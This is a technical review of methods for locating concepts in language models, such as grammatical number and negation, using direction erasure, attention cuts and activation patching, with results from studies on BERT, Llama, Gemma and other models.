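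Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, deleted one direction at two kinds of token position. They asked the model whether it had written a given text. To find the direction, they compared the model's activations on its own texts with those on human texts, and chose the direction from layer 16 at the token just before the answer.

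Removing the direction at the answer position lowered the probability that the model claimed to be the author from about 50% to under 30% on three datasets. Removing it did not affect unrelated tasks, and removing it at layers beyond 16 had no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction at that position to claim authorship.

This result is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction to tell its own texts from others. The model claimed authorship less often regardless of who had written the text, so the deletion may have pushed it towards "no" without making it worse at telling the texts apart. If the activation along the direction is normally above zero for both kinds of text, setting it to zero could act as evidence against authorship. Using LEACE would help rule this out.

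Ackerman and Panickssery also removed the direction from the text tokens. The model's probability for the correct answer then fell in 52.9% to 58.1% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. This effect was small but statistically significant in three of four tests. However, adding the direction at every layer to the text tokens, but not at the answer position, strongly influenced which texts the model labeled as its own.

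The text tokens must carry evidence of authorship, even though the deletion has a weak effect, because the answer position has to get its evidence from them. The direction found at the answer position may represent the decision "I wrote this", while the text tokens encode features of style along other directions. Ackerman and Panickssery did not expect one direction, estimated from a few hundred texts, to capture every sign of the model's style. Adding the direction at the text tokens succeeds, which shows that later computation responds to it there, but not that the model normally relies on it there.

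Sadeghi and Becker found a similar mismatch. When they applied a probe fitted on the last token to every token and kept the highest score, AUROC fell by 0.043 to 0.101. Using the highest score may explain part of the fall, since a single stray token can then determine the result. Still, researchers should fit a new eraser for each new position, as they would for a new layer.

### Why all positions at one layer form a cut

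If the researcher doesn't know which tokens hold the plural, she can ablate it at every token, after the same layer. The argument for this starts from a claim in *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), which compares methods for finding concepts on 29 grammatical tasks. The paper describes the residual stream as a bottleneck because information from the input must be present at some token after every layer to affect the output. The information can move between tokens, as in one task where the effect of the word "No" passed through several later words before reaching the last token.

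In the researcher's example, layers 16 to 32 receive the five vectors that leave layer 15 and nothing else. These five sites are a cut set, a group of points that every path from the input to the output has to cross. Let $H_{15}$ stand for all five vectors together, $H'_{15}$ for the same vectors after the ablation, and $f$ for everything the later layers do. If $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then for grammatical number $y$

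$$I(y;\, f(H'_{15})) \le I(y;\, H'_{15})$$

No calculation can add information about $y$ that its input lacks. If the erasure is complete, the right side is 0, so the output can't depend on number. The later layers can't read the plural again from any token or infer it from leftover facts.

Ablating at "fence" after every layer doesn't give this guarantee if the eraser removes only the plural direction. Attention in layer 20 can copy the plural from "kids" to "fence", and the MLP in the same layer can turn it into a preference for "are" along another direction. The next ablation happens after both steps, so it removes the plural but leaves the preference.

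The last position after the last layer is also a cut set, and it contains only one site. But completely erasing number there would also have to remove the preference for "are", since that preference reveals the number, so the model would fail no matter how it had reached its answer. A complete cut at any layer has the same limitation. It is certain to remove any dependence on number, so its success is weak evidence of where the model stored number.

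A null result is more informative. The correct choice between "are" and "is" depends on number, so a model that still gets both singular and plural sentences right must have kept some information about number. For this task, ablating every position after one layer therefore tests how well the eraser works more than where the model stores number.

Erasing a concept completely is much harder than deleting one direction from every token, as Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks and found a direction that predicted its preferences. Adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's could raise the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. Yet when they deleted the direction from every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same,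 even at layer 23, where adding it had worked best.

When Gilg and colleagues deleted one probe direction after another, as INLP does, new probes still predicted preferences about as well on tasks of the same kind. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model's choice depends on many other directions. Oddly, deleting random directions changed more choices than deleting the preference direction did. The random deletions may have changed the activations by a larger amount, and a control that matched the size of the change would test this.

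Another of their experiments suggests that the deletion failed because it was too narrow, not because it was in the wrong place. They replaced the whole vector at the marker that ends the user's turn with the one from a prompt that listed the same tasks in reverse order. Replacing it at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the model's choice in more than half of cases. In a smaller follow-up that replaced the vector at all layers, 84% of choices flipped, and 31% flipped when the replacement came from a prompt with two unrelated tasks. The vector therefore carried some information about which of the two slots to pick, so the marker seems to hold a decision as well as information about the tasks.

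### What separate erasures can miss

Erasing a concept at each position separately may not erase it from all of them together, because some information exists only in the relationship between two tokens. Tang and colleagues describe earlier findings that models mark an object and the box that holds it with matching IDs, based on their order in the prompt. Whether a peach is in Box 1 then depends on whether the peach's ID matches the box's.

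Take the earlier example of a concept $y = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is +1 or −1, but let $a$ be the ID at "peach" and $b$ the ID at "Box 1". Whether or not the IDs match, $a$ is +1 half the time, and so is $b$. Hence

$$I(y; a) = I(y; b) = 0, \quad \text{but} \quad I(y;\, a, b) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

No probe, even a nonlinear one, can predict $y$ better than chance from either token alone. An eraser for $y$ therefore has nothing to delete at either position, and the refit check passes. But a later attention head can still recover $y$ perfectly by comparing the two tokens.

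As before, LEACE removes nothing, even if the researcher applies it to both vectors together. She should instead delete the ID itself at one of the tokens. She can check whether the match is still readable by training a probe on the product of the two IDs or by using a nonlinear probe on both vectors.

Weak traces of a concept can also add up across positions. Suppose that after an ablation, a probe can still guess the concept with 55% accuracy at each of 100 positions, and the errors are independent. The concept looks almost erased at each position, but a majority vote over all of them is right about 84% of the time. Attention can combine positions in a similar way, so the researcher should also refit a probe on the average of all the ablated vectors, particularly for a concept such as sentiment that is spread over a text.

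The cut also has to include the tokens that the model generates. Suppose she ablates every position of the prompt after layer 15 and lets the model write a sentence. Each new token adds a position, and in layers 1 to 15 that position can read the prompt's vectors from before the ablation, which still contain the plural. If she doesn't ablate the new position after layer 15 as well, it carries the plural into the later layers. *LayerCake* (2025), which presents a method for making answers more accurate, handles a similar problem by identifying new words related to the question as the model writes and applying its intervention to them too.

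### Widening the ablation step by step

Like each set of layers, each set of positions needs its own random control, because editing more tokens disturbs the model more. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) added concept vectors and set a separate maximum strength for each choice of positions, since this choice affects when the model becomes unstable. For a Llama model, the maximum was 80 at the last prompt token, 5 at all prompt tokens and 3 at all tokens, including generated ones.

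The researcher can then widen the ablation in stages:

1. List the likely positions. These include the word that expresses the concept, the words and punctuation after it, and the last token. In a chat, she should add the markers between turns. She can skip the "The" before "kids", since it comes too early to receive the plural.
2. Ablate one position at a time at each layer, with an eraser fitted to that position and layer. A drop in performance identifies a candidate, but a null result doesn't exclude one. If "kids" and "near" both hold the plural and layer 16 can read it from either, deleting one copy may change nothing.
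3. Ablate groups of positions, such as all commas or all words after the subject. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) deleted a concept at the final 12 positions of the prompt, over several layers. As a comparison, she should delete the same concept at an equal number of other tokens.
4. Ablate every position after one layer. She should refit probes at each position, on the average over positions and, if the concept is a relationship, on the relevant pair. If the answer is longer than one word, she also has to ablate each new token as the model writes it.
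5. If this changes the output, narrow the ablation again by leaving one position intact at a time. If the model chooses correctly between "are" and "is" when only "kids" is intact, that token is sufficient at that layer. If it also does so when only "near" is intact, the model has a spare copy, which explains why deleting either one alone had no effect.

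## Tracing when the concept moves between tokens

To find out when the plural moves from "kids" to "fence", the researcher deletes it at each token separately, after one layer at a time. As in the four-layer model, the damage should shift from "kids" in early layers to "fence" in late ones, and this shift is the crossover.

Its shape depends on how the plural moves between tokens. The table gives the expected results for a 32-layer model, assuming that the final prediction depends on the plural being at "fence".

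| How "fence" gets the plural | Deleting at "kids" hurts after layers | Deleting at "fence" hurts after layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 copies it from "kids" | 1–14 | 15–32 |
| Layers 10 and 20 each copy part of it, and the model needs both parts | 1–19 | 10–32 |
| Layers 10 and 20 each copy it, and either copy is enough | 1–9 | 20–32 |
| Layer 10 copies it to "near", and layer 20 copies it from "near" to "fence" | 1–9 | 20–32 |

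If the model needs both parts, the two ranges overlap. If it has a spare copy or passes the plural through "near", there is a gap from layer 10 to layer 19 where neither deletion does any damage. The gap means only that another copy exists somewhere, not that the model has stopped needing the plural.

She can find out where by deleting the plural at all the earlier tokens at once, not only at "kids". If the plural travels through "near", the deletion does damage up to layer 19, and the gap closes. If "fence" already has a sufficient copy after layer 10, the gap remains.

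### Grammatical number in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) ran the two-token version of this test on BERT. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced the verb with a mask token, and checked whether BERT preferred the form that agrees with the subject, such as "goes" over "go" for "the boy". They used INLP to delete grammatical number at either the subject noun or the masked verb, after one layer at a time. Layer 0 in the table means the word embeddings, before any layer has run.

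| Deletion after layer | Accuracy lost, noun | Accuracy lost, hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 27–32 points | 0–4 points |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting grammatical number at the noun hurts performance only up to layer 8, while deleting it at the hidden verb hurts performance only from layer 9. General damage can't explain this, since deleting as many random directions lowered performance by at most 1 point after any layer from 1 to 12. Lasri and colleagues conclude that information about number moves out of the noun's position within the first eight layers, but concede that the gradual decline makes it hard to tell in which of those layers this happens.

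Probing alone would have led to a different answer. A probe could read number almost perfectly at the hidden verb by about layer 7, but deleting it there had no effect until layer 9. After earlier deletions, later layers could evidently restore it. Lasri and colleagues trained probes on the layers after each deletion and found that number largely failed to return after the deletions that hurt the model's accuracy.

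After layer 8, deleting grammatical number lowers the score by only 4 points at the noun and not at all at the hidden verb, although BERT still needs that information. By then, either both tokens have a copy of it or other words do.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, provide evidence that words other than the subject also carry its number. They also studied BERT, but they reversed number instead of deleting it. Their strongest edit changed an activation's component along each of eight number directions from $\lambda$ to $-4\lambda$, whereas deletion would set it to 0. BERT normally chose the right verb form in 91.7% of sentences. After they reversed number at every token after layer 8, it chose the wrong form in 84.6%. Reversing it only at the subject produced the wrong form in 42.5%. An edit this strong at one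 token should outweigh several intact tokens, so the weaker result at the subject is good evidence that number had spread to other tokens.

How number information spreads between tokens depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the verb should be singular, and reversing number there in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also shows this, and reversing number at "author" had no effect. Averaging over both kinds of sentence would give a crossover that is not accurate for either kind.

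### Nouns and verbs need different erasers

Hao and Linzen also reversed number at "author" and "admires" together, which had no effect either. They take this as evidence that BERT spread number even more widely. But they found their directions at subject nouns, and BERT may encode number differently at verbs, so the edit may have missed it at "admires".

Lasri and colleagues tested this possibility by swapping their erasers. An eraser fitted on verbs did no harm at the noun, and one fitted on nouns did no harm at the hidden verb. The probes' noun and verb directions also differed, being roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles in later ones.

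Fitting one eraser on a mixture of nouns and verbs did not solve the problem. A probe trained on the same mixture decoded number perfectly at both words. But its eraser lowered the score at the noun and had little effect at the hidden verb, even in layers where an eraser fitted at the verb lowered the score by about 30 points. Using the same eraser at both tokens can therefore hide half of the crossover, even though it may seem the fairer comparison.

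Hao and Linzen could have missed the number information at the hidden verb if they had used only directions found at subjects. Reversing number along those directions in layers 10 to 12 had no effect at any token. When they found new directions at the hidden verb, reversing number there after layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%.

In the researcher's example, "fence" is a noun with its own number. If she fits an eraser on the number of the noun at that position, she deletes the information that "fence" is singular. To erase the subject's number instead, she has to label each sentence by the number of its subject and include sentences in which the subject and the noun at that position differ in number.

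### Closing the route instead of deleting the content

Deleting the plural at "fence" can't show where it came from. For that, the researcher can cut attention between two tokens. In each attention head, the information that token $t$ receives is a weighted sum,

$$o_t = \sum_s \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s$$

where $v_s$ is what token $s$ offers and $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the share of attention that $t$ pays to it. Setting the weight from "fence" to "kids" to zero in every head of a layer closes the direct route in that layer. The plural stays at "kids", and other tokens can still read it. The method also needs no eraser, so it can't fail because the researcher deleted the wrong direction or left a copy behind.

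It does leave many indirect routes open. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls the collection of indirect paths between two tokens their runway. In the example, the plural can reach "fence" directly, through "near", through "the", or through both. If each jump takes one layer, the number of possible routes through 32 layers is

$$32 + 2\binom{32}{2} + \binom{32}{3} = 32 + 992 + 4{,}960 = 5{,}984$$

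Only 32 of these 5,984 routes are direct. Most of the routes may carry almost nothing, but there are so many that cutting a single layer is a weak test. Hiding "kids" from every other token in layer 15 closes only 171 of them.

Lasri and colleagues made both kinds of cut in BERT, over every range of consecutive layers. Cutting attention in a single layer had almost no effect. Cutting only the hidden verb's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10%, and cutting it in layers 6 to 10 produced nearly all of that drop. Cutting every token's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by up to about 40%, with the largest drop when they cut layers 2 to 8. They conclude that grammatical number moves between layers 3 and 8 and that most of it passes through other words.

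The comparison is evidence of indirect travel, but it does not show that a quarter of the information travels directly. If BERT can replace the direct route with an indirect one, the 10% measures only what it can't replace. Cutting a route in several consecutive layers did less damage when the noun and verb were further apart. Lasri and colleagues link this to the fact that many attention heads tend to attend to neighbouring words.

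### How many layers a cut has to cover

Single-layer cuts have the same weakness in newer models, though not always as strongly. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a marker token followed by a name and a description, and the model reads the option's score from the marker. To see which part the model relied on, they paired every name with another option's description. A fine-tuned version then followed the name instead of the description in 66.9% of 320 questions.

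They blocked each marker's attention to its own option's name and measured how often the model still followed the name.

| Layers blocked | Model follows the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 16, the most effective single layer | About 26% |
| 14–17 | 16.2% |
| All 28 | 3.8% |

When they blocked the link from name to marker in layers 14 to 17, accuracy with the names in their proper places hardly changed (90.0% compared with 90.3%). As controls, they blocked other links over four layers at a time, including the markers' attention to the question and to other options, and none of these changed the result by more than 5.9 points. Blocking the descriptions' attention to the names did not reduce the effect either, so information about the names was not reaching the markers through the descriptions. These results are strong evidence for a direct route from name to marker, unlike the arrangement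 in BERT.

Khan and colleagues had predicted that the markers would read the names in layers 0 to 7, but blocking those layers changed the result by at most 0.6 points. A probe would have seemed to confirm the prediction, since it could identify the name at the marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0.

They also tried concept ablation, deleting one probe direction from the markers over four layers at a time. This changed nothing, but it also moved the scores less than deleting a random direction did, so they draw no conclusion from it. In this study, the attention cut located a route that an inadequate ablation had missed.

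Blocking attention between tokens can fail to stop a concept from moving because a few unblocked layers are enough to carry it. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* put 100 names into five kinds of prompt and asked Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, to repeat the name. The experiment blocked the surrounding words' attention to the name, but the position that produces the answer could still attend to it. In two kinds of prompt, the model then often gave a wrong name or no name at all. Reopening attention in just layers 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20 greatly improved exact copying, and layers 5–6 helped most. If the researcher's model works similarly, she could block attention in most of its layers and still see no effect.

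The information may also move in more than one stage, which a single crossover would not capture. When the same experiment blocked all attention to the name in windows of eight layers, most failures came from windows just past the middle of the model and at its end, with far fewer around layer 24. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Blocking attention to the words that make a model switch language, at one layer at a time and over growing ranges of layers, revealed two critical layers, 0 and 17.

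### Indirect routes in negation

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, traced how the word "not" affects the answer to questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Instead of cutting a link, they replaced what it carried. They took the part of a token's attention output that came from a chosen group of words and exchanged it for the same part from the question without "not":

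$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t - c_{G \to t} + c'_{G \to t}$$

Here $c_{G \to t}$ is what the words in group $G$ send to token $t$, and $c'_{G \to t}$ is what they send in the other version of the question. The experiment covered four layers at a time and used 1,540 pairs of questions that Gemma 3-12B answered suitably. The table shows the largest effect for each link, as a share of the change in preference that "not" normally causes.

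| Link | Layers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" to the words for the answer's category ("the capital of") | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| Category words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Other words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Not" directly to the last token | – | 1.3% |

The direct link has almost no effect, as expected from the indirect route in BERT. The order of the peaks suggests that "not" first changes the category words, which then affect the last token. Yoon and colleagues caution that they tested each link separately, so the peaks do not prove that these steps form one chain. A more direct test would be to replace what "not" sends to the category words and then check whether the later link still matters.

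They also ran the target half of a crossover test, subtracting the average effect of "not" from the last token after one layer at a time. This worked best around layer 25, where it restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. That fits with the negation arriving in layers 22 to 25.

### A sharp crossover in arithmetic

The transfer in BERT is gradual, but in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found a transfer that takes a single layer. Yan asked Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, to add two numbers whose sum is a single token. Yan used activation patching to replace either the last token's vector or the vectors of all the other tokens with vectors from a run on a different sum.

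| Vectors replaced | Layers 0–16 | Layers 17–32 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0% give the other sum | 100% |
| All other tokens | About 99% | About 0% |

Yan also switched off attention in every layer from a given one to the last. Accuracy was about 0% with attention off in layers 17 to 32, but at least 99.9% with it off in layers 18 to 32. Based on these results, the transfer happens in layer 17, though Yan sometimes places the boundary at layer 16.

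The result is clear partly because every token belongs to one of the two groups, so information can't go unnoticed at a third token, as it can when a researcher edits only a noun and a verb. But replacing whole vectors doesn't show what information moved. After layer 17, the last token has everything it needs to produce the sum, which could be the sum itself or parts that later layers still have to combine. Yan also notes that answers longer than one token could make attention matter again.

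*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), which studied subject-verb agreement, has the result closest to the researcher's question. Replacing the subject's vector in early layers changed the predicted verb to agree with the replacement, and attention in layer 13 carried grammatical number to the last token. In the middle layers, two words that follow the subject had also received information from it. So even when a concept reaches the last token in a clear step, other tokens can also hold copies of it.

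### What else an attention cut removes

As in the cramming experiment, blocking attention hides everything that "fence" would have received from "kids", not just the plural. In BERT, hiding the noun from all tokens reduced performance by up to about 40%, while deleting number at the noun reduced it by at most 32 points. The difference may come from number information that INLP failed to remove, or from losing the other information in the noun. Hiding the noun from all tokens also stopped it from attending to itself, which doesn't involve transfer between tokens.

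Cutting a link between two tokens can also disturb the rest of the attention. Suppose "fence" gives 50% of its attention to "kids", 30% to "near" and 20% to itself, and we cut its link to "kids". Khan and colleagues blocked links before the model converts attention scores into shares, which would raise "near" to 60% and "fence" to 40%. Lasri and colleagues set the share to zero after the conversion, which leaves the other two at 30% and 20% but makes the total update smaller. *How Language Models Process Negation* instead lets a token attend only to itself and the first token of the text. The paper argues that this is less disruptive because, in the six models tested, the last token already gave between 64% and 80% of its attention to these two.

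Cutting attention can improve performance. Given "An animal that cannot fly is a", models often continue with "bird". *How Language Models Process Negation* blocked attention in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on such sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% with the best choice of starting layer. The late layers had been promoting words associated with "fly" and overriding the model's correct processing of "not". If a cut removes both a useful route and a harmful one, the two effects can cancel, and the cut can appear to have no effect.

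Competition between routes can also hide one that still works. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on shuffled names, which reduced how often it followed the name to 11.2%. Blocking the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate to 55.9%, which shows that the model was still reading the names.

A cut can also do damage by changing what later layers attend to. In the name-copying experiment, hiding the name from the surrounding words also made the answer position attend to the name much less in late layers. With that attention restored to its original strength, almost all answers named the right person again, though not always in the exact words of the prompt.

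The researcher can avoid some of these problems by using Yoon and colleagues' replacement method. She runs the model on "The kid near the fence" as well as her original sentence, then replaces only what "kids" sends to "fence" with what "kid" sends. This preserves most of what the two nouns have in common, so the change in the answer mainly reflects their difference in number. But it replaces both the attention weights and the values, so she should also replace each separately to see which one matters.

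### When the concept changes on the way

A crossover test requires that the same concept leave one token and arrive at another. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied a task that doesn't meet this condition. They gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim was true, false or impossible to determine. The answer depends on whether the two sentences agree, not on whether the claim contains "not".

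They looked for directions that carry each of these facts, swapped the activations along those directions between prompts, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, using the lowest score from several controls.

| Fact | End of the claim | Answer token |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contains a negation | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| The claim and the assumption agree | 99.9% | 99.3% |

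The negation in the claim seems to disappear on the way to the answer token because the model has already combined it with the assumption. Doan and colleagues add that, for matching events, agreement can't be distinguished from the decision to answer "true", so the answer token may hold only that decision.

Scrambling the directions found for the claim's negation at the answer token lowered accuracy by 37.5 points more than scrambling random directions. From this deletion test alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model uses the claim's negation at that token, but the swaps show that those directions do not reliably carry it.

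The same could happen at "fence", where the directions that predict a plural subject may encode a preference for "are". The researcher could test them on a sentence such as "The kids near the fence hurt", which can continue with "themselves" but not "itself". If deleting the directions she found in the "are" sentences also weakens the model's preference for "themselves", they probably encode number. If it weakens only the preference for "are", they more likely encode the model's choice of verb.

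## What a drop in performance shows about location

Suppose the researcher deletes the plural at "fence" after layer 20, and the model now writes "is". She might conclude that the model stores the plural there. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The model failed because it lost the plural, and not because the edit disrupted its activations in general.
2. It lost the plural itself, and not a preference for "are" that it had already worked out.
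3. The model keeps the plural at this site, and does not just pass it through on the way to the output.
4. The deletion only removed something, and did not add a signal that the unedited model never has.

The model's performance can drop even if some of these are false.

### General damage

Deleting random directions at the same site tests the first assumption, and the result can differ by layer. Jiang deleted all ten of the probe's directions for bracket depth from Mamba-130M, one layer at a time. This removed up to 54% of the model's accuracy above chance, while deleting ten random directions removed up to 16%. But in 5 of the 24 layers, deleting the probe's directions did no more damage than deleting random ones. On Parity, where the probe has only one direction, this happened in 22 of the 24 layers. A drop in accuracy at one of those layers is not evidence that the model uses the concept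 there.

A stronger test is to predict which mistakes the model will make. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences such as "The skater the officers love ... happy" with the verb hidden. The verb should agree with "skater", so BERT has to treat it as outside the relative clause "the officers love". They found eight directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside, then edited the hidden verb's activation along those directions so that it encoded the verb as inside the clause.

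If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, it should now tend to make the verb agree with "officers". The probability of the wrong verb form rose from about 8% by up to 14 percentage points. It did not change significantly when the sentence had no relative clause, or when both nouns had the same number. Editing eight random directions caused only very small changes that didn't fit the predicted pattern. General damage would probably have caused errors in the other sentences too, so these results are good evidence that BERT uses the clause boundary.

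### The concept or the answer

The second assumption is hardest to check near the output, where the deleted direction may encode the choice of "are" rather than plurality. The test with "themselves" and "itself" helps distinguish the two.

The ablation in *From Behavior to Mechanism* leaves this question open. In the study, Llama-3.3-70B received requests that conflict mildly with its values, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. It answered some and replied to others with a clarifying question. The ablated direction was the difference between the average activations for these two groups at the last token of the prompt.

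That direction could encode the decision to ask a question, or how ambiguous the request is. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the replies, predicted whether the large model asked a question with 72% accuracy (chance is 50%). A probe on the large model's own activations reached 87%. So a good part of the signal reflects the prompt rather than the decision.

### Needing a direction without knowing where

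The same experiment is good evidence that asking clarifying questions depends on the direction. Deleting it at all 80 layers reduced the number of replies with a clarifying question from 21 to 9 out of 50 in the first half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the second, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect.

In the first half, 14 replies stopped asking for clarification and 2 started. In the second half, 18 stopped and none started. Some replies still asked for clarification, so the direction seems to account for most but not all of the behaviour.

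The random deletion used as a control may have been too small to matter. The study concludes otherwise because the deletion changed the wording of most replies. But the model always chose the most likely next token, so even a tiny disturbance could change one word and then everything after it. A size-matched random shift would be a stricter control.

Because the deletion covered every layer, these results don't show where the model uses the direction. The direction came from layer 40, but that doesn't show where the model uses it either. The researchers chose layer 40 from within a long range, about layer 36 to layer 76, where probes did almost equally well.

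In the same study, adding the direction at layer 40 raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Layers after 40 can therefore respond to the direction, but an equally strong change might have a similar effect at many other layers.

### Passing through

Even a drop in performance after deleting a concept at a single site doesn't show that the model stores it there. If layer 15 copies the plural to "fence" and the model uses it only in the final prediction, deleting it after any layer from 15 to 32 causes the same drop. If one researcher tested only layer 20 and another tested only layer 27, each could report that the model stores the plural at the layer they tested.

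One could try to locate the concept by testing every layer and picking the one with the largest drop. Jiang did this with three pretrained models fine-tuned to track bracket depth, deleting the probe's direction at one layer at a time. Losses are percentages of the accuracy above chance, with standard deviations over four fine-tuning runs. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 11 in Pythia-160M and 23 in the other two models.

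| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |

In all three models, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at a layer before the one where the probe read bracket depth best. At those layers, it did at least 41 times as much damage as deleting a random direction, so general damage does not explain the drop.

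The exact layers are much less certain. In Pythia-160M, the losses at layers 7 and 11 differ by less than the standard deviation at layer 7, and the probe scores close to its best from layer 6 onwards. In Pythia-410M, the standard deviation is larger than the loss. Picking the largest of many noisy values also tends to exaggerate the peak. Mamba-130M gives the clearest result, since its loss falls from 46.3% to 0.7% over the last four layers while the probe's accuracy rises to 99%.

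But that fall can't mean that Mamba stops using bracket depth. The model computes its answer from the last layer's output, so that output must contain the depth information in some form. When Jiang deleted 256 directions at a single late layer (one of layers 20 to 23, depending on the run), Mamba lost 71% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 10% for random directions.

The sweep therefore measures how much removing one particular direction at each layer lowers the model's performance. The drop can be small because the layer encodes the same information along many other directions. Recovery in later layers can't explain the pattern, since it would make the last layers look the most important. Jiang concludes that neither the probe's accuracy nor the ablation loss is enough to describe what each layer does.

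The mismatch appeared only on the bracket task. On Parity and S3, both peaks in Pythia-160M were at the last layer, with losses of just 3.6% and 1.7%. In Mamba-130M, deleting the probe's direction did not do clearly more damage than deleting a random direction at any layer on either task.

The relative-clause study found a clearer gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Probes detected whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy after each of BERT's 12 layers. But editing this information at the hidden verb had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8, and most strongly at layer 7. In a larger BERT with 24 layers, the effect appeared in layers 12 to 17.

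The end of this range fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT depended on grammatical number at the hidden verb only from layer 9. BERT may use the clause boundary to identify the noun that sets the verb's number, and no longer use it once that information has reached the verb's position. The start of the range is harder to interpret, because later layers could reconstruct the boundary after an early edit.

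Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that their method is linear while BERT is nonlinear, so results from layers where it had no effect need more cautious interpretation than results from layers where it had one. They reversed the information instead of deleting it, so the size of the effect shows how strongly BERT responds to a wrong value, which may differ from how much its performance would drop if the information were missing.

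### How a deletion can create a signal

A more surprising problem is that an edit can work through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

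Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

The direction halfway between the first two units is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. If the input is 1 and we replace the activation along $v$ with its value from a run where the input was 5, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if we had replaced the third unit. The first unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and replacing the activation along $v$ uses that difference to change the second unit, which can affect the output.

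Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this by replacing activations, but deletion has the same problem. With an input of 5, the hidden units are (5, 0, 5). Deleting $v$ changes them to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0. The third unit still holds the correct value, but the deletion created a signal in the second unit that cancels it. A researcher who saw the output fall to 0 would wrongly conclude that the network needs $v$.

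Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In one test sentence, Mary and John go shopping, and the model must predict who John gives some milk to. John's name appears twice, so the model should answer "Mary". It does this using information about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers trained a direction for this information at two places, the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream after layer 8. Then they replaced activations with ones from a sentence with the names in the other order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name this removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

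| Replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't reach the output by itself. Replacing the whole MLP vector, which includes the trained direction, slightly increased the preference for the right name. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect is poor evidence that those weights had learned anything about names.

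Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and regard it as a fact about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that a correct answer can fail the test for it. In the small network, the third unit's direction has a disconnected part too, because some combinations of the second and third units cancel at the output. When they remove that part and repeat the edit from 1 to 5, the output is only 1.8.

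That number depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shorter length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, the output is 5 again. But the output is also 5 for the misleading direction $v$, so with rescaling this test can't distinguish the two directions in such a small network.

Wu and colleagues also object that the 46.7% exaggerates the effect, since the edit made GPT-2 give the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost half of its preference for that name but gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components can contribute to one answer, so a partial shift from a single component still matters.

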